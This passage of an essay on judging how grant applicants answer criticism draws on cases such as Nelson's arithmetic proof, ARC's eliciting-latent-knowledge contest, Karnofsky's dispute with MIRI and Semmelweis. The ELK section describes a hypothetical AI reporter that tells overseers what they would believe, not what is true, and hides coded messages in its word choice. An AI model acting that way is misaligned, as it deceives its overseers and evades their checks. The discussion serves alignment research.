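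Nelson's withdrawal was less informative about the idea, because anyone who could follow Tao's argument already knew that the proof failed. It was more useful to people who couldn't follow it, since Nelson knew the outline best and had the most reason to resist. Even so, two days later Raatikainen (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, doubted that Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw, but admitted being unsure about the later steps. Friedman (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, asked how the proof had got past the proof-checking software that Nelson had mentioned. Nelson wrote that the outline had been only a plan for future work.

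Nelson withdrew only the proof. His retraction ended by stating that the consistency of Peano arithmetic remained an open problem. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, observed that many mathematicians may find this claim bewildering. In her introduction to Nelson's unfinished, posthumously published paper *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015), Sarah Jones Nelson wrote that he went back to work the following day, and that by March 2013 he had written a project proposal in which he claimed to have corrected the error. She also wrote that he had withdrawn the claim "at once", which leaves out the two rebuttals he made first.

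The 2013 version passes Lakatos's first step because it rested on a new claim that other mathematicians could examine, namely that certain bounds in the argument do not depend on the length of a proof. Tao and the logician Sam Buss examined it in an afterword to the 2015 paper. They found that Nelson had changed how he handled the search program to address the old problem, but that a later stage seemed to require the theory to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. They allowed that he might have had another argument in mind. A funder might have taken Nelson's withdrawal in 2011 to mean that he had given up on the idea, but he returned to it in 2013.

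### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, ran a contest with prizes for ideas that survived objections. The subject was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report truthfully what it has learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with the example of a system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge which predicted videos look good. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system has to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so ARC wanted to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

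People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One honestly translates what the system has worked out. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe, so it will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool people into thinking so.

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can respond that the situation makes no sense, or that training would favour the honest reporter after all. If that argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder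 has to find another method. The breaker's situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible, because ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues played both roles in their report and found counterexamples to several of their own methods.

The contest rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* followed from this game. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled every counterexample listed so far, and up to $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and especially promising or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also argue that a listed counterexample was impossible, so they could defend a proposal as well as update it. The list could grow during the contest. ARC gave four people between $1,000 and $5,000 for earlier proposals, then added the counterexamples to those proposals to the list.

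One popular proposal, for example, was to reward a reporter whose answers changed with what was really happening, since the dishonest reporter gives the same answer whenever two videos look alike. The counterexample was a reporter that picks at random among the stories a person would find plausible. Its answers vary, but they are no more honest. Other entrants therefore proposed rewarding answers that helped a second AI with some task, usually guessing the first system's internal state, because random answers should be of little use for that.

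The reporter could still cheat by hiding a code for the second AI in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions where people don't know the truth. Entrants responded by stripping out the wording, allowing only questions with a few possible answers, and requiring those answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then needed a harder counterexample, in which the reporter tells a consistent story but hides the code in details nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Avoiding irrelevant questions would rule out that example, but once tampering is possible, people can't check many relevant details either, including whether any tampering took place.

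According to the Alignment Research Center, versions that the simple code could defeat received an honourable mention, worth $1,000, while versions that required the harder counterexample won prizes, because that counterexample depended on a substantial extra assumption about the world. This gives judges a way to apply something like Lakatos's first step to a theory that makes no predictions. A repair counts if the critic must now assume more to break the theory, and a judge can decide that without waiting years. The judge must be good at finding counterexamples, though. ARC had spent about nine months on the problem, and a generalist grantmaker learns much less from failing to break a proposal.

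ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 altogether. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the full $50,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that an early round covered 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered, so the judges were mainly paying for ideas that held up against the list rather than for originality. The judges admitted that they made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They also warned that missing out on a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

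The repairs above came from many entrants, and ARC put them in order afterwards, so they show how an idea fared under criticism rather than how any one person responded to it. The comments on LessWrong show more about individuals. In a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one winner thanked ARC for the award and tried to rebut one of its counterexamples.

Another entrant, whose proposal had received an honourable mention, commented under the results that the hidden-code counterexample didn't apply to the proposal. An ARC researcher replied that they might have misunderstood it, set out their reading step by step and offered a different counterexample. The entrant then restated the method more precisely, corrected a slip in the original and explained why the new counterexample would fail too. The researcher answered that some details were still open and could lead to totally different behaviour.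 The entrant never gave up the central claim, so a reviewer who gave credit only for concessions would have missed most of the progress. The proposal became clearer, and the critic had to find a better objection.

### When updating leaves nothing to fund

Suppose the corrigibility applicant answers every objection by narrowing her theorem. After the first objection, she excludes systems that can build other systems. A second reviewer says a system might talk its operators out of switching it off, so she excludes systems that can communicate freely. A third says a system might act early if it foresaw being switched off, so she excludes systems that can plan ahead. Each change is a reasonable response to a good objection, and her theorem may well be true, but it now covers little more than simple devices such as thermostats, whose corrigibility was never a concern.

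Narrowing a claim can't make it less likely to be true, because the narrower claim follows from the wider one, but it can easily make the claim less valuable. In a hypothetical case, a theorem about the systems that companies actually build might have a 5% chance of being right and be worth $2 million if it is, for an expected value of $100,000. A version that covers only thermostats might have a 60% chance of being right and be worth $20,000, for an expected value of $12,000. The first would justify a $40,000 grant and the second would not, even though the applicant responded well to criticism.

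Reviewers who only count an applicant's updates will give too much credit for willingness to update. It would be better to compare the first version with the latest and ask which of the remaining claims would surprise a sceptic. Revision doesn't have to remove such claims from a theory. The prizewinning repairs in ARC's contest made the proposals harder to break without giving up their goal.

An author can also do useful work by refusing to update on the main point. Nelson doubted ordinary arithmetic for decades, though nearly all his colleagues disagreed, and his doubts led him to develop a weaker system he called predicative arithmetic. Buss and Tao believe ordinary arithmetic is consistent and don't expect anyone to complete Nelson's proof that it isn't. But they credit him with independently discovering important tools for studying weak systems of arithmetic, and Buss drew on his work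 in defining several such systems. They also thought the methods in his last, unfinished papers might lead to new results.

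## Defending an unchanged position

When an applicant keeps her claim, the old and new versions of her proposal look the same, so a reviewer has only her reply to judge. In a *reasoned defence*, the applicant restates the objection fairly, explains which of its premises fails and why, and states what would change her mind.

The corrigibility applicant could answer the objection about successor systems by agreeing that building a successor defeats the purpose of shutdown, but denying that Definition 3 allows it. She would then offer to withdraw the theorem if the reviewer can describe a successor that the definition misses.

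The restatement shows whether she and the reviewer are arguing about the same thing, which Habryka and the policy applicant apparently were not. Because she names the premise, the reviewer can read one definition instead of the whole theory. From her offer to withdraw, he learns what kind of counterexample to look for. He would learn nothing from "I'll change my mind if someone proves me wrong", because anyone with a theory could write it.

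A reasoned defence can still be mistaken. In his first replies to Tao, Edward Nelson said exactly which step he rejected, but he was wrong about it.

### Whether disagreement alone should lower confidence

Sometimes the applicant has answered a criticism as well as she can, and a reviewer who knows the field better still thinks she is wrong. Philosophers are divided on whether the reviewer's disagreement should itself make her less confident, apart from the reasons the reviewer gives.

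On the *conciliatory view*, it should. David Christensen's well-known example, from 2007, is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. The argument that the first friend should now be much less sure of $43 has three premises:

1. Before the meal, she had no reason to think herself the more reliable of the two.
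2. She can't use her own calculation to show that her friend slipped, because that calculation is what they disagree about.
3. Nothing else about the situation favours her.

She should therefore think $45 is about as likely as $43. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second premise, which Christensen calls independence.

Adam Elga turned this into a general rule in the same year. When two people disagree, each should be as confident in her answer as she would have been, before thinking the question through, that she would be right if they disagreed. Elga argues that rejecting this rule has absurd results. Suppose two people with equally good eyesight watch a long series of close horse races and sometimes disagree about the winner. If each may favour her own impression every time, each will eventually conclude that she has the better record, with no evidence except that the other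 person kept disagreeing with her.

Thomas Kelly defends a *steadfast view*. His argument also has three premises:

1. What a person should believe depends on all her evidence, including the original data and arguments.
2. The opinions of people who have studied that evidence don't replace it.
3. If one of them has read the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, giving their opinions equal weight ignores what the evidence itself supports.

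A person who reasoned well may stay closer to her original view than one who reasoned badly. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that a theory is true, and one reader says 20% while another says 80%. Under the conciliatory rule, both should move to 50%, although the first reader made no mistake. In 2005 Kelly argued that the first reader had no reason to move. By 2010 he accepted that the other reader's opinion counts for something, and that the agreement of many independent readers can count for a lot.

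Conciliatory philosophers reply that the reader who misjudged the evidence also feels sure that she read it correctly, so everyone will think the advice "stay firm if you reasoned well" applies to them. Kelly can answer that a rule may be correct even if people often misapply it. But able philosophers also reject the conciliatory view, so by its own standard its supporters should be less confident in it. In 2010, Elga responded by exempting the conciliatory rule from itself, arguing that no consistent method can recommend a rival method.

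### When the critics are better informed

If the applicant would have expected to be right in only one out of five disputes with her reviewer, Elga's rule implies that she should now give her theorem about a 20% chance of being correct. But even if he is the better judge of alignment research in general, he may be a worse judge than she is of Definition 3, which he has looked at for only an hour.

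Elga also allows an exception that outsiders could easily abuse. People who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many connected moral and factual questions too. Each may already have thought the other unreliable on the whole subject, in which case the rule requires little or no change of view. An applicant who rejects most of the field's assumptions could discount nearly every critic on these grounds, and so could someone whom no evidence would ever persuade.

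She can become less confident and still pursue the project. With a 20% chance of success, a $40,000 grant breaks even if a sound theorem would be worth $200,000. She could update her confidence and defend her claim in the same reply by telling the funder that most people who know more than she does expect the theorem to fail, that she therefore gives it a one in five chance, and that she still thinks six months' work is worthwhile.

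Kelly's view is less useful to a reviewer. Under it, the applicant can stay confident if her argument is good, but a reviewer who could tell whether it was good wouldn't need to study her conduct. Under either view, she still has to answer the critic's reasons, since a new reason is itself evidence.

The conciliatory argument seems stronger the harder it is to check who made the mistake, but it assumes that the critics have examined the question. One funder argued at length with a research group that kept its central position, and an important issue was whether the critics had done so.

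### Karnofsky's objections to the Singularity Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and renamed in 2013. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably be disastrous unless its designers gave it the right goals, and that someone had to work out how to do this in advance. Few AI researchers endorsed the argument.

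Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and later led Open Philanthropy. In an interview with the institute, posted by Open Philanthropy (2011), he said his own doubts mattered little because he knew so little about AI. He gave more weight to the views of people who should know more about it, who mostly ignored the institute's arguments or rejected them for the same reasons he did. This resembles conciliatory reasoning, except that many of these experts had expressed no opinion.

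By the following year he trusted his own objections more. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and made three objections to its argument:

- **An untested theory.** The institute hoped to design a powerful AI whose goals were provably "Friendly", meaning that it would change the world for the better by human standards. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's ablest and most relevantly experienced people had checked the proof, switching the system on would still end in disaster more than 90% of the time. A small error anywhere could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.
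- **Tools and agents.** Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called software of this kind a *tool*, and a system that carries out its own plans an *agent*. He thought an advanced AI could also be a tool, which would be much safer, and that the institute had assumed without argument that it would be an agent.
- **A very specific scenario.** The institute's work would matter only if AI developed in a particular way, with a sudden jump to a system far beyond human ability. Karnofsky put the chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant at over 90%.

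He also had doubts about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and the two famous supporters mentioned to him, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with its specific views. It had passed up chances to test itself on achievements that outsiders could recognise. A theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803 of that year's $541,080 budget.

His objection about self-scepticism is the most relevant to judging replies. He wrote that when other people rejected the institute's arguments, it should have sharpened or re-examined those arguments, but it often seemed to conclude that the people were less rational. He saw no good evidence that its staff were unusually rational, and he expected that believing they were would make them too selective about whose criticism they took seriously. This was his impression of the institute and its supporters, and he noted that the new leadership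 seemed more willing to test itself.

Karnofsky also said that replies authorised by the institute, or better achievements or endorsements, might change his own mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of those replies, and said he would probably try to raise money for the institute if they convinced him it was an outstanding opportunity.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, read a draft of the post. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky called this a significant mark in the institute's favour, because it made him expect improvement.

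Muehlhauser wrote in the comments under Karnofsky's post that before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and almost no detailed tracking of what its major projects cost, but that it now had all three. Another commenter suggested that earlier donations had made the improvements possible. Muehlhauser replied that many of the changes had cost very little and came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. He blamed the long delay on "a gap in general rationality", conceding much of Karnofsky's point.

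Yudkowsky defended the technical position in June 2012 by disputing two premises of the objection about tools. One was that a tool would make the institute's expertise unnecessary. He argued that a tool able to plan better than people would need much the same machinery as an agent, including a model of the world and a way of searching for good plans, and that designers would need the same skills to see how it could go wrong.

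Yudkowsky disputed the other premise, that a system is safe if it only displays its plans. If such a system recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might have no way to check its reasoning. Its designers could require explanations that people would understand and approve of, but the highest-scoring explanation might then be a misleading one. He also pointed out that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other prominent AI researchers had not proposed tools as the obvious solution. This fairly answered the charge of neglect, but it didn't show that tools were a bad idea.

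Yudkowsky mostly gave a reasoned defence, quoting the objection and explaining which premises failed and why. He came closest to saying what would change his mind when he challenged others to write down a tool's design in precise mathematics, and said he would then show a neutral judge how it would go wrong. This was a real commitment, but nobody could hold him to it at the time because nobody knew how to write such a design for a system more capable than people.

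In July Muehlhauser replied to the rest of the post. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had few endorsements and that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality. He denied that its case depended on one narrow scenario. He said the institute wanted to gather experts to work out which approach to AI was safest, who might well decide to use tools along the way.

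Karnofsky thanked them both but was not persuaded. He accepted that some of his criticisms lost force if the institute had such a broad mission. But a donor can check whether a group with a narrow mission has produced what it promised. A group that will do whatever reduces the risk gives the donor less to check, so it needs to be more impressive overall. An applicant who answers "your theorem covers too few systems" by saying that her real aim is to understand corrigibility in general weakens that objection but also gives the funder less to check.

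### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky described his change of view in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky, 2016). In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if the experts didn't endorse the institute's arguments, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He had guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments.

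After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. The biggest change came in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though Bostrom stated it more clearly and carefully. The book received a lot of favourable attention, though Karnofsky would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher argue that tools would solve the problem. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced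 him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

Deferring to experts had misled him because the relevant experts had never examined the question. He concluded that no academic field covered the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. The conciliatory view gives no reason to defer to people who haven't formed an opinion. Before treating experts' silence as a rejection of an outsider's theory, a reviewer could ask two of them whether they have read it.

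MIRI's replies seem to have had a smaller effect. Karnofsky credited MIRI with improving its operations, which addressed some of his criticisms. He had also believed that many of its supporters relied on the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. A conversation MIRI published helped convince him that its staff expected to show much higher probabilities. He mentioned that learning about *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, made him think agents might be easier to build than tools, though he still saw some potential in tools.

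Some of the influences were social, though Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who later investigated the MIRI grants. In the shorter *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he added that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

It is also hard to say why Bostrom succeeded where MIRI hadn't, because he both wrote more clearly and worked at Oxford. If clarity made the difference, MIRI could have defended the same position better, but if it was his position at Oxford, the quality of MIRI's replies mattered less than Karnofsky's 2012 criticisms suggested.

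### The review of five papers

Karnofsky now accepted that MIRI had identified a serious problem. In 2016, Open Philanthropy investigated the separate question of whether MIRI's research would help solve it, with far more effort than most applicants could expect.

The research was part of an agenda called Agent Foundations, an attempt to describe mathematically how an ideally reliable AI would reason. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove, and the fifth was about how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

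Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four papers, as did outside reviewers drawn from a group of seven professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was confidential and not yet written up, so only one adviser and Daniel Dewey, a staff member, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it all.

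Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper. It considered the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

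Before the review, MIRI said that the reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, probably whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor verdict was only weak evidence against substantial progress. For example, if the chance of unimpressed reviewers was 90% with substantial progress and 95% without it, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.95, and the verdict should barely change anyone's mind about MIRI's progress.

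A prediction like this is more credible when the author makes it in advance, as MIRI did. But any applicant could make one, and it would protect bad work as well as good. One way to test it is to see whether people who have spent longer on the subject think better of the work. Open Philanthropy had a little evidence that they did, because Paul Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest of the four advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. But he may have collaborated with MIRI on some of its earlier work, so his opinion may not have been entirely independent.

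Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, after deciding against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years that would have covered much of MIRI's funding gap. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) says that Open Philanthropy made the award "despite strong reservations" about the research. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its assessment, partly because few people were clearly qualified to make one. It also wanted more researchers and more varied approaches in the field, hoped that a newer MIRI programme on machine learning would do better, and thought MIRI deserved support for having described the alignment problem so early. Part of the money compensated senior staff for time spent on the review.

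Open Philanthropy's grant depended little on MIRI winning the argument about its research. After the review, Open Philanthropy had no stronger case for the theory than before. It was paying for other things that MIRI had done or might do. It expected to renew the grant the next year, but said that a renewal two years later would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from the newer programme, or some other new benefit.

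### Why the funder gave more

Fourteen months later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended the larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of MIRI's budget (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). The main reason was a very positive review of one piece of MIRI's work, *logical induction*, by an unnamed machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was rated highly by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research.

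Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. If a statement has a probability of 70%, a bet on it costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The method keeps adjusting the prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader who found a pattern that the prices didn't reflect could keep profiting from it, so the prices must eventually reflect every pattern that such a trader could find.

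This work was the fifth result from the 2016 review, which MIRI had not yet written up at the time. MIRI published the paper that September, so another expert could read it closely. New work and an outside review both contributed, but Open Philanthropy already knew about the result when it made the smaller grant, and it said the review had changed its mind. It did not mention any new reply from MIRI to the earlier objections.

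One enthusiastic review can mislead a funder that has consulted many people. If a mediocre result has a 10% chance of delighting any one expert, a funder that asks 15 experts independently will find at least one enthusiast 79% of the time. Open Philanthropy seems to have recognised the limits of its evidence, since it wouldn't normally have made a comparable grant because of one such review and was still sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now had a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and one well-qualified enthusiast is better evidence that research might be extremely valuable than that it is probably good. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had since made several others in the field.

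Replies to criticism played no visible part in the next grant either. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. The funder saw the basic arguments for and against MIRI much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave a further $7,703,750 in 2020, bringing its four grants for general support to about $14.6 million.

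The grant pages give only the funder's stated reasons, and MIRI's staff read the first three of them before publication. But both they and Karnofsky's account indicate that MIRI's defence of its technical work kept the disagreement open, and that the funder's opinion changed when people outside MIRI examined the ideas.

A funder can do this on a smaller scale for an unknown applicant. Dewey spent 100 hours on a $500,000 grant, which in proportion would be eight hours on a $40,000 grant. A logician could read Definition 3 in that time, and would probably learn more about it than a generalist would from another round of replies.

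### What became of the research

MIRI later gave up much of its research, but not because it accepted the reviewers' criticisms. In December 2020 it announced that a newer, mostly unpublished programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. The Agent Foundations researchers left later that year, and some continued the work independently. MIRI has since concentrated on arguing for an international halt to developing more powerful AI, and on how governments could enforce one. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for a halt in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

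As of 2026, MIRI no longer pursues the programme that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. It changed course because it had come to expect powerful AI too soon for its research to matter. The advisers had warned that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI's decision doesn't show that the reviewers were right about everything, since MIRI had not concluded that it was working on the wrong problems, and the theorems about logical induction still hold.

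## Ignoring critics and escalating against them

Suppose the reviewer e-mails the corrigibility applicant his objection about successor systems and hears nothing for three weeks. She may have no answer, but she may also be ill, think that Definition 3 obviously covers the point, or have mistaken the objection for a passing remark. If the e-mail went to her spam folder, she isn't ignoring the objection at all. The reviewer can rule out most of these other explanations by writing again and saying that the decision depends on her answer. If she still sends nothing, or sends another essay on the urgency of alignment, she probably has no answer.

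Silence on a public forum is harder to interpret, because an author there may face dozens of critics and nobody has told her which ones matter.

### What an author owes her critics

The philosopher Helen Longino gave the best-known account of how researchers should treat criticism. In her view, a scientific community is objective to the extent that its members' criticism can change what it believes. She sets four conditions. The community needs recognised public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and public standards that critics can appeal to. Its members should have roughly equal intellectual authority, though differences in expertise can count. Finally, there must be *uptake*, which means that the community changes its beliefs over time in response to dissent rather than merely tolerating it.

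An author can contribute to uptake without conceding, because on Lee and Schunn's account of the condition, members of the community can respond with new data, reasons or arguments as well as by modifying their beliefs. The condition also applies to the community as a whole, so if a colleague has already dealt with an objection under the applicant's post, she needn't repeat the answer. Longino requires a response only to criticism that bears on the community's goals, so the applicant needn't answer a commenter who complains that her theorem ignores unemployment.

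In 2014 Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín pointed out that dissent about climate change and evolution has confused the public, derailed policy and forced scientists to spend resources on replies, so they asked whether the duty to seek out and engage with dissenters has limits. Many philosophers had said that dissenters deserve a hearing only if they respond to criticism of their own views and share some standards for judging theories. Intemann and de Melo-Martín argued that these criteria don't work.

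The criterion about taking up criticism is easy to misapply, because a scientist who thinks a dissenter's reply is mistaken will be tempted to say that he hasn't taken the criticism seriously, and the dissenter can say the same about her. The criterion about standards would exclude anyone who objects to the standards themselves. So even if the duty has limits, nobody has a reliable rule for deciding which dissenters it doesn't cover, and an applicant can't excuse her silence just by calling her critics unserious.

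Lack of time is a better excuse, because it doesn't require the applicant to judge anyone's character. If 60 people comment on her post and a proper answer takes 20 minutes, answering them all would take 20 hours. But the 60 comments may contain only five different objections, which she could answer in a single post in under two hours. A reviewer can pick out the best objection in the thread and check whether she answered it. If she replied to ten confused commenters but skipped the one who described a successor system in detail, lack of time doesn't explain the omission.

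The excuse hardly works with a funder. Philosophers usually ask what established scientists owe to dissenters, but here the dissenter is asking for $40,000 and the funder wants one question answered.

### Perelman's silence

Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, has a reputation for ignoring everybody. He proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem from the early 1900s. It says that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge must be a sphere, perhaps a distorted one, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman posted the key steps of his proof online in November 2002 and March 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. He later turned down the Fields Medal and a $1 million prize.

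Yet Perelman did answer technical questions. He lectured at MIT on 7, 9 and 11 April 2003, which *Poincaré Conjecture Proved* (Weisstein, 2003) called his first public discussion of the results. Later that month he gave three more lectures at Stony Brook, followed by a week of informal discussions, which Stony Brook University (2003) advertised as partly a response to questions from the audience. According to The New Yorker, he kept answering questions by e-mail after he returned to St Petersburg. *If it quacks like a sphere* (Ornes, 2006) also reported that he had helped people understand the proof and had effectively disappeared only in the last year, causing some controversy.

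By 2006 at least two teams of experts had checked Perelman's proof without finding a significant gap. This took a lot of work because Perelman often compressed steps that another author might have spread over many pages. That June another leading mathematician, Shing-Tung Yau, lectured on a version of the proof that his students had written up. Yau said that Perelman's work often lacked complete details and that Perelman refused to communicate with other people. Perelman could have spared his colleagues a good deal of work, and perhaps an argument about credit, by writing more himself.

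Perelman's silence did little harm to his proof, mainly because experts could check it without him. He had posted enough for them to reconstruct the argument, and he had taken questions when they were starting to read it. They were also willing to spend years on it, since the problem was famous and he was already a respected geometer whose new techniques they wanted to learn. The corrigibility applicant has no such readers, so if she stops answering e-mails after a month, nobody will spend three years working out the theorem she had in mind.

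### From complaints to threats

Escalation ranges from a grumble about the process to a threat. The following scale uses invented examples.

| Step | What the applicant might do | Innocent explanation | Damaging explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint of unfair treatment | Tell the funder that the reviewer read only two pages | He did read only two pages | She blames the process because she can't answer the objection |
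| Attack on motive or competence | Say that the reviewer is protecting his own grants | He has a conflict of interest that he didn't disclose | She assumes that anyone who disagrees is corrupt or stupid |
| Appeal to the public | Send an open letter to the funder's donors | Private complaints failed and the matter is urgent | She wants to win by pressure instead of argument |
| Threat | Promise to ruin the reviewer's career | Illness or desperation, which may explain a threat but doesn't excuse it | She is willing to coerce people who disagree with her |

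A reviewer should check whether a complaint is true before counting it against the person who made it. Even an attack on motives can be relevant, since Goldman says a layperson may reasonably consider an expert's interests and biases. But a motive can only explain why a critic might be wrong. A critic who is protecting his own grants may still be right that the applicant's definition fails to cover successors. Threats are the hardest to excuse, and some conference reviewers have received them too.

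### James Smith's value of pi

James Smith, a retired Liverpool merchant, believed that a circle's circumference is exactly 3⅛ times its diameter, which would make pi 3.125 instead of about 3.1416. He was capable in practical matters and sat on the board that ran the Mersey docks.

His value for pi, 3.125, is easy to refute. A regular 24-sided polygon drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, has a perimeter of about 3.1326 diameters. The circle goes around the outside of the polygon, so it must be longer, and pi can't be 3.125. Archimedes had used the same method with 96 sides some two thousand years earlier.

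In 1861 Smith published his correspondence with an unnamed mathematician who had tried to correct him. Augustus De Morgan, a professor of mathematics in London, wrote about eccentric theories in the weekly *Athenæum*. He explained in *A Budget of Paradoxes, Volume II* that Smith began by assuming that eight circumferences equal 25 diameters, and then showed that every other value led to an absurdity. The other values led to absurdities because they contradicted his assumption. Someone who reasons this way can reject any calculation he is shown, including the one with the polygon.

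After the *Athenæum* ridiculed his book, Smith answered on 25 May 1861 with a letter to the editor, which appeared as an advertisement. *De Morgan's A Budget of Paradoxes*, a modern study, lists the letter among its sources. For years afterwards Smith sent letters and pamphlets to the Royal Society and to many mathematicians, and De Morgan was his favourite target. In the title of an 1866 pamphlet, he placed De Morgan "in the pillory without hope of escape". On the scale above, Smith attacked his critics' competence and appealed to the public.

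Smith got attention but apparently converted no mathematicians. De Morgan kept answering him in print, partly to show people how such theories look when many are collected together. The columns became a book after De Morgan's death. They contained so much about Smith that the editor cut a little of it, along with some of De Morgan's answers, as the preface to *A Budget of Paradoxes, Volume I* explains. Other authors also wrote to De Morgan this way, and a reviewer in The Spectator mentioned the letters in which they defended their theories and abused him. Readers were very fond of the book, and it is the main reason people still remember Smith.

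Much of what people know about Smith's behaviour therefore comes from De Morgan, who enjoyed making fun of him. But the polygon refutes Smith's value of 3⅛ regardless of whether De Morgan was fair, or how politely or persistently Smith argued for it.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian obstetrician, was right about something far more important than Smith was, and he escalated further. In 1847 he was an assistant at the Vienna General Hospital, where many women died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. The death rate was much higher in the clinic where doctors and students delivered babies than in the one run by midwives. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected, and he made them disinfect their hands with chlorine. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020)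 reports that the fever killed more than 7% of mothers a year in the doctors' clinic from 1840 to 1846, and 1.27% in 1848, the first full year of disinfection.

Some of the objections Semmelweis faced were reasonable. In an 1850 editorial translated by Kadar and Croft, the editors of a Paris medical journal pointed out that epidemics of childbed fever rise and fall anyway, so the drop didn't prove that disinfection had caused it. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, thought the same. A Copenhagen professor named Levy also doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's nails could kill anyone, according to Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*. Lynøe and colleagues suspect that doctors also objected because accepting the results would have meant admitting responsibility for thousands of deaths.

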